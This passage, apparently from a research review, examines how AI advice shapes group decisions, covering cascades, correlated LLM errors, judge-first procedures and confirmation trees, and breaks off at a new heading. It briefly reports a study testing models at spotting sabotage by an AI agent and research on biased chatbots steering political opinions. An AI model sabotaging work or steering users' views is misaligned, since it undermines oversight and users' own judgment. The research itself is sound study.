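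Someone whose answers are right 64% of the time should also count their own judgment. If they disagree with three unanimous advisers, the advisers have about an 88% chance of being right. Against a majority of two to one, the chance is only 57%. By this standard, people deferred too little to unanimous advice about reoffending, because when all three advisers were right, 46% of those who had been wrong kept their answer. However, trees trained on the same 500 cases probably share some errors, so the true chances are likely lower than these figures.

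The evidence for social pressure is weak. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, but others said they treated it as a vote count. People who reported feeling more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Tsuchiya and Baba also tested advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone on another 88 people, but these features did not reliably change how often people followed the advice. The researchers also didn't control when the advisers agreed, and advisers probably agree more often on easy cases. To separate pressure from evidence, they could show different people the same case with different splits among the advisers, and tell some of them that the advisers are copies of one program. If those people still followed the majority more than they followed a single adviser, they would be responding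 to something other than evidence.

### When members speak in turn

People can also pass an AI's mistake on to one another. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people who judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression and sees both the earlier judgments and an AI verdict that is the same for everyone. A mistake could spread in the same way in a meeting where members consult one AI and then state their views in turn.

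In the model, the weight of a source that is right with probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the weights of independent sources add up. If each person's impression is right 65% of the time, it has a weight of 0.62. An AI that is right 75% of the time has a weight of 1.10, as much as about 1.8 people. The first person should therefore follow the AI even if her own impression contradicts it. The second person then learns nothing new from her statement and should follow the AI too, as should everyone after that. All 25 members agree, and they are right 75% of the time, the same as the AI alone. If they had formed their own impressions without AI and voted in secret, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

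Each member is making the best guess from the available evidence, so this can happen without anyone being lazy or submissive. An AI somewhat less accurate than the members can have a similar effect. As soon as one member openly agrees with it, the AI and that member together outweigh the next member's private impression. The group can overturn the AI's verdict only if two members in a row disagree with it before that point.

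Economists studied these information cascades long before LLMs existed. People who speak in turn can start following one another without any AI, so a secret ballot, where members can't see each other's votes, is a demanding comparison. The AI adds a common starting point, which can keep members' private impressions from reaching the group.

Real people don't weigh evidence so exactly. Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment on news stories, in which the AI was more accurate than the participants. The average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much as three to six judgments by other people. Most people gave the AI too little weight, while a minority relied on it enough to follow it immediately. In simulations, when different people received different AI signals, more of their private information continued to reach others.

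*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that trains on a population's beliefs and then gives that population a summary of them. In the model, specialized systems that train on local or topic-specific data improve learning, but replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The result is purely theoretical, but it is consistent with the simulations by Lu and colleagues and with Fügener and colleagues' tests of personalized advice.

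### From private advice to discussion

None of these experiments let people discuss the AI's advice with one another before deciding. Discussion could help in some cases. If one of the 25 employees knows that a large customer is about to leave, her knowledge barely affects the average, because she gives her own estimate a weight of only 0.2 and is one person in 25. In a meeting, she could tell everyone. But discussion could also make things worse. If five employees each say they expect sales of about 80,000 and nobody mentions the chatbot, their colleagues may mistake its single estimate for five independent ones.

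In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss a social issue privately with a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or presented both sides, and then discuss the same issue by text with another person. People who had talked with the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more, although they tended to trust it less. Those who had talked with the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with their partner. So an AI that always agrees with its user may not make the user harder to talk to, even if it leaves them less willing to reconsider. The sample was small, every participant talked with a chatbot, and the issues had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether private advice makes pairs more accurate.

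Larger experiments that combined private AI with group discussion have tested other kinds of help. Li and colleagues used a reflection chatbot that was supposed to stay neutral. In the hiring task by Córdova and colleagues, the private AI facilitator did not have the right answer. Users could defer to either AI's suggestions about what to consider, but neither AI was meant to give an answer that could spread through the group.

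*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child protection teams that used an algorithm in real decisions, suggests that working in groups may have contributed to the algorithm's success, but it could not directly compare groups with individuals.

A direct test would give groups a question with a known answer and randomly assign each group to have no AI, one AI that everyone consults privately, or a different AI for each member. Researchers would record everyone's answer before the advice, after it and after the discussion. They could then see whether members talk one another out of the AI's mistakes or treat its repeated answer as independent confirmation. They could also require members of some groups to say which of their reasons came from an AI, so that the others could count its opinion only once.

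## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

The 25 employees who forecast sales would do far better with 25 different AIs than with one if the AIs' errors were unrelated. Although rival companies build the leading models, they train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Most measurements show that these models often err together, though how often depends heavily on the measure.

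### A correlation that random guesses can match

For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro gave three 2024-generation models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a forecast of 0.7 for something that didn't happen was an error of 0.7. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

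By the effective-number formula, three such models count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for an unlimited number of them.)

But every model's error is measured against the same outcome, which is enough to make the errors correlate. Suppose two people who know nothing each write down a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the questions resolve yes. Both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. That is almost as high as the correlation among the three models, even though the two people share no sources or misconceptions.

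The figure of 1.2 is still useful for judging averaging, which would reduce the variance of the models' errors by only about 15%. However, much of the remaining error may come from uncertainty about the future that no forecaster could remove. Spiro also compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on crowds. If individual Metaculus users answered these same questions, their errors would also be measured against the same outcomes, so their correlation might be well above 0.3.

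Correlating models' forecasts instead of their errors keeps the outcome out of the calculation, but forecasts can also correlate because they are all good. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven LLMs' forecasts for 104 football matches had a correlation of 0.943, which could reflect shared bias or shared knowledge of which teams are strong.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) measured what each model adds to a team. They tried every permitted way of averaging five forecasts from five newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points each. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed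 more from the others'. With so few questions, the ranking could change, but the result suggests that only some pairs of models are nearly interchangeable.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions test this more cleanly because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

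Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers include wrong options that look right, and people fall for the same ones. A fair test has to compare people and models on the same questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Question difficulty explains little of this correlation, which fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty. Across three sets of questions, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and simulated panels of ten people were equivalent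 to 4.0 to 5.8.

This comparison favours people because the answer most of them gave was treated as correct. If most people misread a sentence, their mistake counts as correct, and models that read it properly appear to share an error. The gap between models and people is therefore probably smaller than measured here, though its size is unknown.

### Stronger models share more of their errors

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from 2026 to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs for which the researchers had an answer key.

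| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small open models and six leading ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The leading models' errors were correlated even across the three companies. Among the six leading models, pairs from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as pairs of Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for each question's difficulty for the small models barely changed the results.

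Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the high correlation. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong and two models err independently on 4% of questions. Each model then appears to be wrong about 8% of the time, and the mistakes in the key alone give their apparent errors a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding mistakes to the key hardly affected the correlation among small models, but small models err so often that a few wrong answers in the key make little difference. On a second set of 300 pairs, the three models from different companies agreed with the key only 71% of the time and had a correlation of 0.60. A few mistakes in the key can't explain that much disagreement, but the models may share a standard that differs from that of the people who wrote the key.

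A high correlation also doesn't mean that models make many shared mistakes. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, like the leading models in the table, both are wrong on about 5% of questions. If the error rate is 34% and the correlation is 0.20, like the small models, both are wrong on 16%. The stronger models therefore make far fewer shared errors, although these are a larger fraction of their total errors.

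Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to explain why switching model families may not help much. Among 15 open models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Acceptance was judged by simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, and with another type of classifier the share rose slightly instead. According to the formula, if both models err 20% of the time, the same drop in correlation reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. When choosing a second AI, its accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

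### Why votes rarely beat the best model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of questions. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every combination of three models, using up to 30 models, on three benchmarks. The vote beat the best of the three models in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of combinations on the three benchmarks. Beating the best model is a demanding standard when the user doesn't know which one is best, but the results give little reason to expect weaker models to correct a strong one.

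The average correlation between pairs of models can't even show how often a vote will fail. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, with one of these two patterns of errors:

| Question | Wrong in the first pattern | Wrong in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B |
| 2 | B | A and C |
| 3 | C | B and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | None |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair of models is wrong together on one, so all the error correlations are zero. But the majority is right on three questions in the first pattern and only one in the second.

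Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no vote among models' answers can be right when every model is wrong. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, so the true rate could be lower.

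### What a split panel tells the user

Condorcet's theorem concerns whether the majority is right, but someone who asks several AIs also sees how they split. Sasahara and colleagues extend the theorem to calculate how often independent advisers visibly disagree. They count a panel as split when at least two advisers take each side, since a lone dissenter may just have made a mistake. Five advisers who are each right 70% of the time split in 44.1% of cases. As the panel grows, both a split and a correct majority become nearly certain.

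As a panel of advisers grows, a correct majority and a split both approach certainty, and the advisers' accuracy, p, determines which does so faster. In a large panel of K advisers, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))^K, and the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like p^K. These rates are equal at p = 4/5. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens with 6 advisers at p = 0.6 and 14 at p = 0.7. A split panel often still has a correct majority, so a user who treats every split as a failure would lose trust in the panel even as its majority became more reliable.

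Shared errors usually reduce dissent among models, and in simulations by Sasahara and colleagues they also made unanimous wrong answers more common. The nine models in Kohli's test agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimity therefore didn't make an answer nearly certain, but a user could still reasonably prefer a unanimous answer, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when the models disagreed.

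### When models discuss their answers

Discussion might correct individual models' mistakes, which a vote leaves in place. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that three small models estimated the number of disks in a jar more accurately after a discussion. They then tested discussion on three other tasks: reviewing research papers, spotting sabotage by an AI agent and forecasting the 2026 football World Cup. Each time, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the models' separate answers. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussing either the jars or the papers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Alur et al., 2026) describes an earlier forecasting study with the same pattern.

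Mixed groups still didn't reliably beat their best member. Google's model did better alone than the group on the jars and the World Cup, and Anthropic's did better alone on the papers. But Google's model was the weakest of the three on the papers and the sabotage task, so a user could not have known which one to trust. Discussion among different models may therefore be useful mainly for reducing the risk of choosing the wrong one.

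Copies of one model can also converge without exchanging reasons. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 copies of a small model different roles and opinions and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. When the same copies wrote alone, they lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended its discussion with even less variance than that run's copies had when writing alone. These topics have no correct answers, so the result shows a loss of variety but can't show whether the copies share errors.

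Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found an even stronger tendency to agree. Shao replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, using one agent per person and starting each agent from that person's answer. Among groups where every person had spoken, 51% of human groups ended unanimous, compared with 85% of agent groups using a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups were unanimous even when the agents couldn't see one another's messages, so most of the agreement came from the model rather than the discussion. When Shao replaced the familiar cards with neutral words, 74% of the reasoning groups unanimously chose a wrong answer. Researchers who use copies of one model to predict how a human group will deliberate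 are therefore likely to overestimate both how much the group will agree and the value of that agreement.

### Have human forecasters absorbed the models' errors?

Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced people, using 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models may both approach the truth as evidence accumulates, so Spiro controlled for movement toward the eventual outcome. With this control, the crowd moved 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecasts, which is indistinguishable from zero.

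The 95% confidence interval, −2.7% to 7.3%, makes wholesale copying by this crowd in that period very unlikely but is consistent with a small influence. If the true effect were 2.3%, a study of this size would have had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. The crowd forecast is also a median, so it could stay the same even if a minority copied an AI.

The study's main weakness is timing, which a larger sample would not fix. Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts with those of models that were not available in early 2023. People could have deferred completely to the ChatGPT of that time without moving toward GPT-4o's later forecasts. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to these models, since the crowd was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. The result therefore provides very little evidence about ordinary users today.

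Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models overestimated the chance of a yes in similar categories, especially technology. He suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. This is plausible, but the correlation of 0.87 rests on only five categories. The shared outcomes are again a problem, because if few of the technology events happened, people and models could both look too optimistic without having learned anything from each other.

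### How shared model errors could become shared human errors

For the models' common errors to reach people, the models must err together on the questions a group actually faces, and members must give the models enough weight. Their own knowledge or their discussion must also fail to correct the error. The example of the 25 employees shows how much the first two conditions matter. If each employee gives a different AI a weight of 0.8, and the AIs' errors have correlation r, the squared error of the group's average is

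64 × (1 + 24r)/25 + 0.64

The error of the group's average is 3.2 if r = 0 and 64.6 if r = 1, which is equivalent to everyone sharing one AI. At r = 0.56, the correlation among the three leading models from different companies, the error is about 38. That correlation comes from right-or-wrong verdicts, so applying it to sales estimates is only an illustration. Using different models would then remove about 40% of the error that a single shared AI causes, but the average would still be much worse than without AI, when the error is 16. Different AIs would improve this group's average only if r were below about 0.21.

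Even then, people who share an error with the models may not have gotten it from them. If all 25 employees would have overestimated sales anyway, an AI with the same bias adds little new error. But it could make the error harder to notice, because an employee who checks her estimate against three chatbots may take their agreement as confirmation.

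## Does it help to judge first and consult the AI afterwards?

The 25 employees who forecast sales could write down their own estimates before asking the chatbot. But if they can revise them after seeing its answer, the AI's error can still enter every estimate. Psychologists call this sequence of judgment, advice and revision a judge-advisor system. Tsuchiya and Baba used it in their experiment with several AI advisers, and many people still gave up right answers. The company could instead collect the employees' estimates, ask the AI separately and combine the answers by a fixed rule, so that no employee sees the AI's figure.

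In the earlier example, the squared error of the employees' average was 16 without AI and about 65 when they gave the AI a weight of 0.8. Suppose that writing down their own estimates first makes them move only halfway to the AI's figure. The squared error of their average is then 100 × 0.5² + 16 × 0.5², or 29, which is better than 65 but still worse than 16. If the company keeps the original estimates, it can combine them with the AI's figure itself and give the AI a weight of only 0.14. Employees have no reason to choose a weight that low, but it reduces the error to 13.8.

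In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first assessed cases themselves, then saw an AI's assessment and gave a final one. On average, they moved about 51% of the way from their first assessment to the AI's, and time pressure increased the AI's influence.

### People who judge first rely on the AI less

In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, people watched contestants talk on the TV show *Golden Balls* and predicted whether they would cooperate. An algorithm flagged some of the videos, and people relied more on flags they saw before a video than on flags they saw after it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found a similar pattern among 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a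 colleague for a second opinion, so committing to an answer may make people less open to other people's advice as well.

Relying less on an AI helps people who are more accurate than it is and can harm those who are less accurate. Judging first would be more clearly useful if it also helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) found that it did for physicians. They diagnosed most accurately when they received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, less accurately when they received it with the clinical information, and least accurately without AI. Those who diagnosed first also processed the clinical information more thoroughly. However, the physicians had to think aloud, which may have made them engage with the advice more than they would in a busy clinic.

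Other experiments found no such benefit. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, AI advice helped people detect deepfakes, but its timing made no difference. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customized GPT-4 either before or after answering difficult written cases. Those who consulted it first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising their answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of consulting the AI first. Physicians using conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google, scored 75%.

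That trial also shows how an AI's answer can depend on the physician's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it often didn't. When it seemed to confirm a physician's diagnosis, it may therefore have been partly repeating what the physician had just told it. It would be safer to give the AI only the case and save its answer before anyone mentions the physician's.

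### How a second person breaks the tie

The hybrid confirmation tree, defined by Berger and colleagues, is a simple rule for combining separate judgments on questions with two possible answers. A person and an AI decide independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides. A human therefore approves every final decision, but nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is good.

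Suppose people are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 11.25%.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 15%.

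The total accuracy is 86.25%, higher than that of the AI alone or a majority vote of three people (84.4%). The first person and the AI disagree in 35% of cases, so the tree uses an average of 1.35 people per case, compared with about 2.4 for a majority vote that calls the third person only to break a tie.

If the first person copies the AI, they always agree, so the second person never decides anything and accuracy falls to 80%. Accuracy is also 80% if the first person judges independently but the second copies the AI, and 75% if the second copies the first. The tree therefore depends on both people judging without seeing anyone else's answer.

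Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But in all six datasets, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree. The worked example gives the opposite result because it assumes that people and AIs make errors independently, but in practice they tend to find the same cases difficult. For these tasks, the reason to use the tree instead of the AI alone would be accountability or human oversight.

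The tree also lets a group choose whether it would rather miss more cancers or have more false alarms. Most AI classifiers give a probability, and someone has to set the threshold above which it counts as a yes. If the threshold is so low that the AI calls every lesion cancer, the group diagnoses cancer when either doctor does. If it is so high that the AI never calls a lesion cancer, both doctors must diagnose cancer. Thresholds in between give intermediate rates of both errors.

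### Separate votes against AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, using 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The ten datasets include diagnoses by dermatologists and endoscopists, and judgments of news headlines, product reviews and deepfakes. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

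In some of these datasets people saw the AI's advice along with the case, and in others they answered first and then revised. The table shows five of the ten.

| Task | When people saw the advice | Gain from the tree, in points | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal rearrest | After answering | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin lesions (20 dermatologists) | After answering | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfakes | After answering | 4.6 | 42% |
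| Book reviews | With the case | 2.2 | 22% |
| Beer reviews | With the case | 0.3 | 30% |

The tasks differ too much to show whether advice works better before or after people answer, and the gains for skin lesions and beer reviews could be due to chance. But the tree clearly kept its advantage when people were asked to answer first.

The advantage comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree. In 100 typical cases, the AI alone was right in about 21 and the person alone in about 13. When only the AI was right, people who saw its advice accepted it just 34% of the time, while a second person who hadn't seen the advice sided with the AI 71% of the time. When only the person was right, people who saw the advice kept their answer 80% of the time, but the second person chose that answer only 47% of the time. The tree therefore resolved about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, compared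 with about 17 or 18 for people who saw the advice.

These rates make the worked example more realistic. The first person and the AI are both right in 60% of cases, the AI alone is wrong in 15%, and the first person alone is wrong in 20%. Accuracy is then

60 + 15 × (share of wrong advice overruled) + 20 × (share of right advice adopted)

With the rates for advised people, this gives 60 + 12 + 6.8, or 78.8%. With the rates for second persons, it gives 60 + 7.1 + 14.2, or 81.3%, so the tree's lead over the AI's own 80% shrinks from more than six points to about one. This is only an illustration, because the rates are averages over tasks of differing difficulty, but it shows that much of the theoretical gain depends on independent errors.

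The comparison also favours the tree because the tree uses a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while the advised person works alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping people away from the AI. A fairer test would let advised people consult a colleague equally often.

Berger and colleagues paired up answers that people had given separately, so nobody in these datasets served as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that every case was contested and might take more care. The first person might take less care, knowing that someone else would catch some of the mistakes.

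### When advice does better

In sixteen further conditions, people saw an explanation from the AI, usually along with its answer. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. The three where it was worse all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If their errors were independent, the tree would be right about 70% of the time on this task, far less often than someone who simply accepted the AI's answer.

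The count of 11 wins somewhat overstates the tree's advantage. In three of those 11 conditions, also from the hotel task, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's prediction. Without these, the tree won 8 of 13 comparisons. In the four hotel conditions where people did see a prediction, the tree never did reliably better than advice.

Advice can also outperform the tree when people are good at judging it. In the worked example, an advised person matches the tree's 86.25% by accepting 75% of the right advice that contradicts them and rejecting 75% of the wrong advice. This requires being as good at evaluating the AI's answer as an independent second person is at answering the question. An explanation that exposes the AI's mistakes could make this possible, but the explanations in these datasets did not consistently help people tell right advice from wrong.

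A more serious weakness is that when the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people advised by the AI and 17.2 points less accurate than people without AI. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed these losses overall. But an AI with good average accuracy might usually be wrong about a rare disease or an unusual defendant, and the tree would make those decisions worse.

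A shared AI can also spread its mistakes across groups that use the tree, although the tree limits this. In the worked example, if the AI is wrong about a case, a committee reaches the right answer only if both its members are right, which happens 56% of the time. If a thousand committees considered that case with the same AI, about 440 would get it wrong, compared with about 156 if they each used a majority vote of three people instead. If the first member of every committee copied the AI, all thousand would be wrong.

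### What the rules cost in time and skill

Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered before consulting the AI and 631 seconds when the AI went first, a difference that could be chance. Excluding six participants who hadn't followed the procedure raised the first average to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than when the AI went first.

If time is short, judging first may not be worthwhile. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*) gave 393 people partly conflicting documents about a civic problem and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use an LLM during the first third, during the last third, throughout or not at all. Those who had the LLM from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes,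 but those who started alone did better when they had 30. A committee that gives members only five minutes to form independent views may get weaker views than if it had offered the AI immediately.

The tree's main drawback is that it needs a second person to break ties. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to the most skilled people, since they would then see only the contested cases. A hospital could have junior doctors read every scan and senior doctors decide only when a junior doctor and the AI disagree. The choice of second person matters because people paired with a weak tie-breaker did worse in the tree than they would have done with AI advice.

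All these procedures depend on people who can still judge without AI. If years of relying on AI lowered people's unaided accuracy from 75% to 65%, the tree in the worked example would be right 78.7% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. The evidence on skills is mixed. Berger and colleagues cite education studies in which people who relied on AI learned less, and others in which people benefited from trying problems before getting help.

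Even if people learn from an AI and remain more accurate after it is withdrawn, their majority vote may not improve. Suppose three doctors' individual accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. If their errors stay independent, their majority's accuracy rises from 84.4% to 89.6%. But if they have all learned the AI's blind spots and now miss the same cases, it falls to 80%. Testing each doctor separately would show the same improvement in both situations, so an evaluator would also have to count how often a given pair of doctors miss the same case. This would happen in 4% of cases if their errors were independent and 20% if they were identical.

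### From votes to discussion

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions together. Teams that received an algorithm's advice early adopted it more readily and made better decisions than teams that received it late. But they put less effort into working out together how the available information related to the outcome. When the algorithm was poor, relying on it more and reasoning less made their decisions worse. Delaying the advice therefore protects a team against a poor algorithm, but makes its decisions somewhat less accurate when the algorithm is good.

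Early access to AI may also leave members with less to contribute. Among participants given 30 minutes in Zhi and colleagues' experiment, those who had the LLM from the start remembered less of the source documents. Participants worked alone, but a group member who can't remember a document can't easily use it to challenge a colleague or the AI.

The tree can also end the process when discussion is most needed. In the hidden-profile example, each of the three judges starts out preferring the worse candidate. If the first judge and an AI with the same facts both choose that candidate, the process ends with their answer. Asking a second judge wouldn't help, because that judge would agree with them. Independent votes work best when each person has most of the relevant information and makes different mistakes, as two doctors might when reading the same scan.

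A group that needs to pool facts could still record everyone's private answer, discuss the question without AI, and only then look at an answer the AI produced separately. Members could share what they know before the AI's answer influenced them. If the AI's answer differed from the group's, they could examine the reasons it gave or ask someone outside the discussion to decide. This would take longer than a vote, and experiments on timing conflict on whether it would be more accurate than consulting the AI at the start.

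On questions of value, a tie-breaking rule can't make the group's answer more accurate, and counting the AI's answer as a vote would give the AI a say in what the group ought to want. Recording members' positions before consulting the AI is still useful, because the group can then see who changed their mind afterwards and in which direction.

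## When opinions converge, have people learned or been steered?

Suppose five committee members disagree about a car ban, consult an AI, and afterwards all support the ban. The opponents may have learned that a shuttle bus could take disabled residents to the clinic. Or the AI may have argued for the ban more skilfully than against it. A record of the members' positions would look the same in both cases, and a question of value has no agreed answer to check them against. Researchers therefore have to judge how people changed their minds.

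### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence can help to tell learning from steering, but each of them can mislead.

| Evidence of learning | How steering could produce it | How learning could fail to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| People move toward what informed deliberators conclude | A chatbot pushes them the same way with false claims | They learn something the deliberators never heard |
| People can restate the reasons on both sides | A chatbot explains both sides but presses one harder | They remember their conclusion but forget the argument |
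| The change lasts | A slogan sticks in the memory | They later hear a better argument |
| The change has no link to the model's own leaning | A neutral model pushes everyone toward the majority | The model leans toward the better argument and explains it well |

Evidence on whether changes of opinion last is mixed. The moderating effect of the Socratic dialogues in *Beyond argumentation* had partly faded after a month. By contrast, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) quotes a finding that a weekend of human deliberation can influence voting preferences a year later. The two results concern different outcomes, so they don't show that people's influence on one another lasts longer than an AI's.

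To test whether convergence is linked to a model's leaning, researchers need to know what that leaning is. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that a model's positions are harder to elicit reliably than they first appear. A model that looks balanced on average might also lean left on one topic and right on another. Researchers can get around this by using chatbots with a known bias. *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which such chatbots swayed people of either party after a few exchanges. The research shows that chatbots can steer opinions, but not how often ordinary models do so.

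### What a Deliberative Poll measures

The test with the most data compares an AI's influence with that of a Deliberative Poll. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this procedure in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it. Organizers survey a representative sample and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then retake the survey.

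*Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* (Mendelson, Siu and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll on drug-resistant infections in six countries. The researchers randomly assigned 2,419 people either to deliberate for about ten hours over two days or to answer the same two surveys without deliberating. Support rose significantly for three quarters of the 45 proposals. Participants gave their final answers confidentially and never had to agree on a verdict, which Mendelson and colleagues contrast with the pressure to reach consensus in citizens' juries and assemblies.

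A poll can steer people too. Specialists in drug resistance and policy reviewed this poll's briefing materials. They were best able to catch mistakes, but they may already have favoured action. A rise in support could therefore reflect what participants learned, how the materials presented the problem, or both.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

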